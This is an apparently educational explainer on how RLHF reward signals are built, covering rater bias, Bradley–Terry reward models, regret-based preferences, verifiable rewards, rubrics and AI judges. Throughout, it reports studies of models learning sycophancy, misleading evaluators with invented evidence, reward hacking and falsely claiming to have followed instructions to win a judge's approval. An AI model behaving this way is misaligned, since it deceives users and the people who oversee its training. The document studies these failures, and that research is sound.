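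A bias that all the raters share can raise their agreement while lowering their accuracy, which makes the data look more reliable than it is. Suppose that in one comparison out of five, a fluent wrong answer fools every rater, and the raters behave as before on the other four. Agreement rises to 78%, because raters who all make the same mistake agree. The first equation would give each rater's accuracy as 88%, but it is 67%. A majority vote of three raters is right 74% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 80%.

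Careless answers can be biased too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict about harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that many of these answers don't express preferences, because people often answer questions they have no opinion on.

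### Biases that raters share

One such bias is a preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model fitted to upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the trained model wrote longer but worse answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites this result, along with evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers sound assertive.

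Evaluators are also biased towards answers that agree with the user. Unwarranted agreement is called *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public comparison data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and tested how well these features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward, so even a weak preference can matter if it is consistent.

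Agreeing with the user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to mark how far each answer in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
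| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is harmless. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Anthropic's crowd workers favoured it by only 3.4 points, and the Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3. Developers can probably reduce the bias by changing the raters and their instructions. But the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so differences between the raters may not account for the whole gap.

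### When the model learns what raters approve

Raters may judge a model less accurately after it has been trained on their approval. Wen and colleagues had people evaluate a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct.

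RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 47% to 70% with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and from 41% to 65% with one trained on judgements of similar arguments. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the later outputs, so reduced effort does not explain the increase. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote, even when the programs were wrong.

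In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but couldn't check them against the text. The training code also cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model being trained didn't have enough information to answer. After they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

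Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Even so, the effects that Wen and colleagues measured are probably larger than a well-built training run would produce. The experiment by Wen and colleagues mostly shows what happens when the grader can't tell a true answer from a plausible one. Graders can have this problem without a bug, for instance when a rater has only three minutes with a long document. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

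### Experts, and raters who use AI

Experts also disagree with one another. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared research reports, with three judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Experts may still be right more often than contractors, since agreement doesn't measure accuracy and long reports are hard to compare.

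The 36 writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026) agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.71 against about 0.41 for the research reports. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect, but values from different tasks are only loosely comparable. The experts gave absolute scores, but each scored nine texts written to the same instruction and so could compare them while scoring. Their closer agreement therefore may not weaken the case for comparisons.

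Language models now compete with crowd workers on simpler labelling tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 American crowd workers labelling tasks from published papers and found that the workers agreed with other human coders less often than language models did.

When a model suggests labels to human raters, the labels they give may no longer reflect their own judgement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 raters in which suggestions from a language model made raters more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model then scored much higher against those labels than against labels from unaided people. If several raters follow the same model, they also share its mistakes, which voting can't remove.

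Some raters use AI without permission. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models to write text, and a survey in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. These figures concern writing, so they may not apply to raters who choose between answers. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reports that contractors working on OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell contractors what revealed their AI use.

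Raters' hidden use of AI is harder to detect when they compare responses than when they write them, because a choice between two responses has no style to examine. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring raters by how much information their answers contain beyond what language models could supply. A rater who copies a model would get a low score, even if the copied answers were good.

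A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for some carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption doesn't cover sabotage, which is more damaging because a deliberately wrong vote can cancel an honest one.

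## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

A reward model has to turn a limited set of human comparisons into a score for every new output.

### From a language model to a scorer

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, which has already learned a great deal about text. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and its output layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard conversion. The developer removes the output layer and adds a small one that turns the hidden state at the last token into a single number:

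r(x, y) = w · h_last + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h_last is the hidden state at the last token, w is a vector with one weight for each entry of h_last, and b is a constant. The last token is the natural choice because the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole answer.

The new layer usually starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. In each training step, the model scores two answers to the same prompt, one that a person preferred and one they rejected. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

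*CRISP* (2026), a project on judging cultural propriety, used fairly typical settings. It trained all the weights of language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, making two passes through the data in batches of 32 pairs. *OR Else* (2026) used a less compute-intensive method, freezing a compressed model with a billion parameters and training only a small scoring network of about a million weights on 8,000 pairs. Even on its training pairs, it picked the preferred answer only 60–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

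### The Bradley–Terry model

Training requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Most reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. The gap that corresponds to a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If 73% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99.

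The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With r_w for the winner's score and r_l for the loser's, it is

L = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

and its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

∇L = −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) (∇r_w − ∇r_l)

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The factor in front, 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), is the probability the model gave to the loser being preferred, so the update tends to be larger when the model gave the human's actual choice a low probability.

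| Gap r_A − r_B | Predicted share for A | Loss if the rater picks A | Push if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B | Push if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick A and the other 27 pick B. When A's score is 0.99 higher than B's, each vote for A pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, and each vote for B pushes them together with a force of 0.73. The totals, 73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73, are both 19.7, so the gap stays at 0.99.

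Most pairs, however, get only one vote, so widening the gap between the two rewards always lowers the loss on that pair. Only opposite votes on similar pairs, or stopping training early, can keep the gap from growing. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) limits training to two passes through the data, partly to avoid what it calls brittle reward patterns.

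The gap between two answers' rewards reflects how consistently people prefer one, which can differ from how much better it is. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer with a spelling mistake fixed, but only 60% prefer one with a false date corrected, because few of them check dates. The gaps are 4.60 and 0.41, so a policy that could make only one of these corrections would gain about eleven times as much reward from fixing the spelling. Errors that raters tend to miss therefore count for little in the policy's training goal.

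### What comparisons leave open

Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the differences between them or the loss. The comparisons don't determine that number, so an answer that scores 7 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

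Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt does little harm when each attempt is a single answer, because the prompt's value shifts by the same amount and the advantages stay the same. It does matter if a developer discards every answer below a fixed score, because the cut-off is then stricter for some prompts than for others. In tasks with several steps, the constant can change which behaviour is best.

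The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the score gaps add up to 1.99, so the model predicts that 88% prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real preferences can be circular, because different qualities decide different comparisons. If two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, the model fits best when it gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although no pair splits evenly. Some researchers avoid this by dropping the single score and looking for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy.

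Comparisons provide the least information about outputs unlike the ones people saw. Suppose every answer in the data has between 100 and 300 words, and people usually prefer the longer answer in each pair. A reward model that always favours length fits these data as well as one that stops favouring it at 300 words. But the policy changes during training, and if longer answers always get higher rewards, it will soon write answers of 2,000 words.

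### One score for people who want different things

A reward model usually pools everyone's comparisons. If 60% of raters prefer a formal answer and 40% a casual one, the formal answer scores 0.41 higher. This gap accurately summarizes the votes, but the policy with the highest reward always writes formally, so the 40% never get the style they prefer. Raheja and Pochhi cite work by Xiao and colleagues, who call this *preference collapse* and find that it most affects groups with few members in the data. The reward model can learn to score the two cases differently only if something in the prompt reveals which style a user wants.

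Collecting more pairwise comparisons may not reveal how raters' preferences differ. Suppose half the raters in one group rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, so the reward model gives all three answers the same score each time. But the best compromise differs, because everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't reveal such a mix of preferences, and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. OpenAI's raters did rank several answers for InstructGPT, but a loss that breaks rankings into separate pairs loses this information.

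### Do comparisons express reward or value?

When Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of a simulated robot, they assumed that the choice depended on the sum of the rewards within each clip. A rater might also consider where the clip leaves the robot. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast-moving car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the clip with the imminent crash has the higher sum, though most people would presumably prefer the escape.

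Knox and colleagues propose that people choose by *regret*, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. For one step,

regret = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a)

where V∗ and Q∗ are the values under the best policy. This is the advantage under that policy with the sign reversed. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

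The predictions can differ widely, as the running example of a program with a draft answer shows. Submitting the draft has a reward of 1 and a value of 1, while checking it has a reward of −0.2 but a value of 1.6. Suppose raters compare one step of each. If they go by reward, the gap is −0.2 − 1 = −1.2, so only 23% should prefer checking. If they go by regret, which is 0 for checking and 0.6 for submitting, 65% should prefer checking.

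To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, apart from small bonuses and penalties. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 people. On choices held out for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Among pairs of driving stretches with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the stretch that left the van better placed.

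The evidence favours regret by a modest margin. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicts individual choices well. The participants also knew the exact rewards, which real raters don't. Regret's practical advantage showed up mainly when data were scarce. With enough comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal driving, though the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model.

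*SP3O* (2026) also objects that the regret model assumes raters know, or can estimate, how much better the best action would have been. The paper's own model falls between the two and requires less of raters.

Developers can also influence whether people compare stretches of behaviour by regret or by summed reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed participants in the delivery game either the regret or the summed reward of each stretch, and their choices moved towards the measure they saw. Training participants to judge by either measure also worked within that game, but only the training in summed reward carried over to a new game, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings.

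### What happens when an advantage serves as the reward

Suppose people choose by regret, but a developer fits a model that assumes they choose by summed reward. In the example, 65% prefer checking, so the model learns a "reward" for checking that is 0.6 higher than for submitting the draft, although the true reward is 1.2 lower. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that such a model learns an approximation of the advantage under the best policy.

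Using the exact advantage as a reward is harmless. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so no plan can beat taking the best action each time, whatever the discount factor. It also makes learning easier, because it matches the reward produced by the ideal potential in the discussion of reward shaping: 0 for checking and for submitting the checked answer, −0.6 for submitting the draft, and −0.56 for going back to the draft.

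The problem comes from the constant that comparisons can't determine. If raters compare clips of equal length, adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices. But it rewards the program for taking more steps if the number is positive, and penalizes it if the number is negative. The table shows the return from each behaviour, starting with the draft. The best one is in bold.

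| Added to every step | Submit the draft at once | Check once, then submit | Check and go back, forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | **0** | −2.65 |
| +0.5 | −0.10 | 0.95 | **2.35** |
| −1 | **−1.60** | −1.90 | −12.65 |

All three rows fit the comparisons equally well, but adding 0.5 makes the program never submit anything, and subtracting 1 makes it submit its draft unchecked to end the attempt.

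Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. They compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action it scored highest, a choice the constant doesn't affect. The two differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the agent could collect positive reward by going in a loop. Their remedy is to include clips that run past the end of an attempt, where the reward is known to be zero. This moves the constant towards the right level but doesn't fix it completely.

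A learned advantage also goes out of date when the environment changes, because it includes a forecast about the old environment, while the reward describes only what the designer wants. If the checking tool starts to crash half the time, submitting the draft at once becomes the better choice, as an earlier table showed. A program trained on the true reward could discover this through practice. A program trained on the learned advantage, which still scores checking higher, would keep checking until people made new comparisons.

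### Whole answers, conversations and unfinished answers

For most language model training, the dispute between regret and summed reward makes no difference. When raters compare two finished answers to the same prompt, both answers start from the same state and nothing comes after either, so their regrets differ by exactly as much as their summed rewards do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts that regret fits shorter segments better, but its simulated raters compare whole attempts by summed reward.

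The distinction also matters in conversations. When a user asks about tax, a reply that asks which country they live in doesn't answer the question, but it leads to a better answer later. A rater who prefers it for that reason is judging its value. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT have commonly trained the model on each reply as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since it ignores the later turns. If the score is an advantage, setting γ to 0 is correct, because the rater has already taken those turns into account. Adding up the scores over a conversation would bring back the problem of the constant. If a typical reply scored 2, five replies would total 10 and two replies only 4, so the model would learn to prolong conversations.

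Unfinished reasoning raises the same issue. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge a partial solution by imagining how it will continue and what else the writer could have done. They developed a training method based on regret. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way scored 80.5% on a test of school mathematics, against 77.3% with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Another method that doesn't use regret scored 79.7% and did better on several other tests. The training pairs came from AI models and answer checks, so the results show that the method can train a good model but provide little evidence about how people choose.

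A standard reward model can't reliably judge half an answer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested models of seven sizes and types. The models picked the preferred answer 84–94% of the time from the full text, but only 48–60% of the time from the first half of each answer, which is close to guessing. Training had used only the score at the last token, so it had not made the scores at earlier tokens meaningful.

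Nikulkov added two terms to the loss. One pulls the score at every token towards the final score. The other pulls it towards the score at the next token, following the Bellman equation for a task with no discount and no reward before the end. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on half-answers rose from 51% to 85%, while accuracy on full answers barely changed. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of an 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10. So one network can supply both the reward, at the last token, and an estimate of value before it. The estimate is a forecast of the model's own final score, so any errors in that score carry over to it. It also reflects how answers in the training data tend to continue, which may differ from what the policy would write.

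### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers still widely use *scalar* reward models, which output one number. *CodeScaler* (2026) uses one to score programs during reinforcement learning and to choose among finished candidates, even though programs can often be tested automatically. Recent progress has come largely from better data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public collections, and kept 26 million. They trained eight models of at most 8 billion parameters with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The best model trained only on those 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

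The data was selected in two stages. In the first, people carefully checked a small set of comparisons, and language models labelled many more using similar human-checked cases as examples. A reward model was then trained on the result, and the next round concentrated on comparisons like those it still got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage and language models filtered or relabelled the remaining millions of pairs without human involvement.

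Adding more comparisons did almost nothing by itself. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons didn't improve results over the small starting set, whereas a model trained on about 290,000 selected comparisons beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Filtering by language models without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points.

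The gain also depended on the information and tools the human checkers had. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the gain was 0.4 points, which may be noise. It rose to 1.1 points when they were given notes on what to look for in each case, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants and run code. This is a strong argument for spending money on raters' time and tools before buying more labels.

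Many public labels appear to be wrong. When Liu and colleagues took pairs they had discarded, swapped the winner and the loser, and added them back, the average benchmark score rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. But filtering by agreement may also remove or reverse minority preferences, because a model of majority opinion can't distinguish them from mistakes. This problem may not show up in such benchmarks.

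Reasoning reward models write out an analysis before giving a verdict. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) describes how to train one on ordinary comparisons using reinforcement learning. The model reads a prompt and two answers, discusses them and names the better one. It earns +1 if its choice matches the label and −1 if not, with a similar reward for keeping to the required format.

According to Kawabata and Sugawara, scalar models are sensitive to superficial features and do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of task, while reasoning models generalise better. In their own tests, training on 5,000 comparisons raised the average accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model from 45.3% to 55.0%, but a stronger model of the same size went from 75.0% to 74.7%. Also training the stronger model to use lists of criteria, and to ignore misleading ones, raised its accuracy to 78.5%. Without that extra training,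 the stronger model reached 78.4% when a model four times its size wrote the lists.

Whether a scalar model or a reasoning model does better seems to depend on the subject. Liu and colleagues compared their best standard scalar model with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, at its highest effort on a benchmark of difficult comparisons. The reasoning model scored 100% on programming and 90% on reasoning problems, while the scalar model scored 79% and 76%. On knowledge questions, the scalar model led by 77% to 68%. Working through a program step by step can expose an error, but it helps less when the model lacks the relevant fact.

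Reasoning also takes more compute. A scalar model scores an answer in one pass, while a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens for each verdict. If it can only compare two answers at a time, comparing every pair among 16 attempts takes 120 verdicts instead of 16 scores. A reasoning model rewarded for agreeing with human labels also learns the raters' biases. If raters favour answers that flatter the user, its analysis earns +1 for choosing the flattering answer.

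## Using automatic checks, rubrics and AI judges as the reward

Some tasks don't need human raters because a program can check whether an answer is right. For others, developers have a language model, called a *judge*, check the answer against a list of what a good answer should contain, or give the judge only general principles. Lists can cover more tasks than programs, and principles can cover more still, but each step leaves more to the grader's judgement.

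### Mechanical checks

A program can set the reward by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or by running code against *unit tests*, which give the code inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For formal proofs, the program can use a proof checker such as Lean. Researchers call these rewards *verifiable*. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, links their rise to the success of DeepSeek-R1.

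*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first training it on demonstrations. The model had to give its final maths answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the correct one. A compiler and a set of tests graded its code. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The model also earned an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between special tags, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself.

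On AIME 2024, a maths competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also reasoned at much greater length, and increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, an AI researcher says that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models earlier in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

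DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Mechanical checks take very little effort per answer. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. At one minute per answer, people would have needed about 89,000 hours to grade them.

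Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect an automatic check, but it repeats the same mistakes. If a set of tests never tries an empty list, a program that crashes only on an empty list will pass every time, whereas a second human rater might notice the problem. Answer matching can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. The weak point of a proof checker is usually the formal statement of the theorem, since a valid proof passes even if the theorem was mistranslated.

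Better scores after training don't prove that the check taught the model anything. *Sailing by the Stars* cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards could work like correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. In such cases, training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had.

### What a passing answer can still lack

Suppose two programs find duplicates in a list. One compares every pair of entries, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million entries, and the other goes through the list once. Both pass the tests, which use short lists, and both earn a reward of 1, so training does not favour the faster one. This kind of reward also does not favour code that is readable or a proof that a student could follow.

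R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward didn't penalize this as long as the final answer was right. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Since the share can't exceed 1, a right answer in mixed languages never scores below a wrong answer in a single language.

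A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that keeps the answer check but adds criteria penalising spurious steps in a mathematical argument. Applying these criteria requires a grader that can read the argument.

### Rubrics and their arithmetic

A rubric lists criteria, each with a weight, and a grader marks each one as met or not met. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical advice, is the best-known example. It has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or roughly ten per conversation, which a GPT-4 model applies to each answer. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things like misinformation. The score is

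score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

with anything below 0 raised to 0.

Suppose a rubric gives +5 for naming the right treatment, +3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the right treatment and recommends an unsafe dose, without mentioning a doctor, scores (5 − 4)/(5 + 3) = 1/8.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics as a training reward, with a slightly different sum. It phrased each pitfall positively ("avoids an unsafe dose"), gave it a positive weight, and divided the sum by the total of all the weights. The example then scores 5/(5 + 3 + 4) = 5/12.

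| Answer | HealthBench formula, before raising to 0 | HealthBench formula | Pitfall phrased positively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment, when to see a doctor, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right treatment, unsafe dose | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/12 |
| Nothing useful, but safe | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| When to see a doctor, unsafe dose | −1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only an unsafe dose | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If u is the score before negative scores are raised to 0, the score with positive phrasing is (2u + 1)/3, so the two scores put the answers in the same order. The difference comes from raising negative scores to 0. This is reasonable in a test, but a model trained on that score would get the same reward for a useless answer as for a dangerous one.

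Rubrics make expert knowledge easy to reuse. A clinician writes the criteria once, and a judge can then apply them to any number of answers, including kinds of answer that didn't exist when the criteria were written. But the judge doesn't grade anything the rubric leaves out, whereas a rater comparing two answers may notice it.

### Do rubrics train better models?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs, a judge used the rubric to give each answer a single overall score from 1 to 10.

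| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A judge's score, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics from a language model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics from a language model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics from clinicians | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a good reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the plain score and the best rubrics. Rubrics alone did about as well as a reference answer alone. So the two partly substitute for each other, and a developer who already has expert answers gains less from rubrics. Rubrics that a model wrote from expert answers also did as well as those the clinicians wrote, so developers could spend less on clinicians.

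The weights made only a small difference. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than one general list used for all prompts. Asking the judge for one overall score based on the rubric worked better than adding up its verdicts on each criterion, although the sum makes it easier to see why an answer got its score.

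In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Rubric training in science also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, by up to 7% relative to training on the plain score. This suggests that rubric training does more than teach the model what the judge scores highly, but the GPQA-Diamond gain is much smaller than the relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench.

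### Who writes the criteria

Language models now write most training rubrics. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used several models to draft criteria for each of about 110,000 prompts, then merged the drafts. A model then compared two strong answers to find what would separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how the code handles a rare input and how long it takes to run. Stricter criteria help because once every attempt meets every criterion, the model can learn nothing more from the rubric. Medical and writing prompts had more than 30 criteria on average.

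When Li and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions but replaced the rubrics with their own, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Their best 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2, but on GPQA-Diamond it scored 58.5 to GPT-5's 85.7. HealthBench uses rubrics and an AI judge, which gives models trained to satisfy rubrics an advantage.

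Rubric writers often work from sample answers. *RankBuffer* (2026) shows a model seven answers ranked from best to worst and asks for three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5, which stay fixed throughout training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, argue that criteria drawn from contrasts between answers can miss requirements that all the samples meet or all of them break. If the prompt asks for Spanish and all seven answers are in Spanish, the ranking gives no reason to include a criterion about language. They instead had their model write the rubric from the prompt alone. On prompts with explicit instructions, 48% of its criteria matched one that experts had written, compared with 32% for a system that had learned from contrasts.

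In that other system, described in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a rubric writer and a judge in turns, holding one fixed while the other learned. Both earned a reward when the judge, using the rubric, picked the answer that the preference data marked as better. This raised average accuracy on preference benchmarks by 4.7%. But a rubric can separate two particular answers without describing the task well. When Liu and Wang gave their own rubric writer a similar reward, the share of its criteria that matched the experts' fell from 48% to 39%. General qualities such as accuracy replaced specific demands such as writing entirely in Spanish. The rubrics still predicted preferences on the same prompts about as well as before, so a test of preferences alone would not have shown the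 loss.

Kawabata and Sugawara's reasoning reward model, described in the previous section, learned to use good rubrics and ignore misleading ones. A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a limited number of human critiques to train a judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. This improved results on all seven benchmarks tested.

### Judges that run code

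Even with a good rubric, a language model may misjudge whether an answer meets it. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user asks for advice on choosing a college and wants the answer to contain the letter p at least 15 times. One answer contains 16 and the other 13. Xu and colleagues' judge, which only reads the answers, preferred the one with 13 in all three repeats, whichever answer came first. Liu and Wang's judge wrote a line of code to count the letters and was right all six times.

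A policy can learn to exploit an AI judge that only reads its answers. Liu and Wang used Xu and colleagues' judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 541 prompts with checkable instructions. After training, the model explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 answers, up from 1 before. The share of prompts on which it strictly followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, while its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, rose from 52.9 to 62.0. A human rater might also believe such claims, but they don't affect a program that checks the word count.

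Liu and Wang also changed how the criteria add up. Their rubrics contain hard rules, which an answer either meets or doesn't, and softer qualities graded from 0 to 100:

score = number of hard rules met + (average quality grade)/101

The last term is always below 1, so no amount of polish makes up for breaking one more rule.

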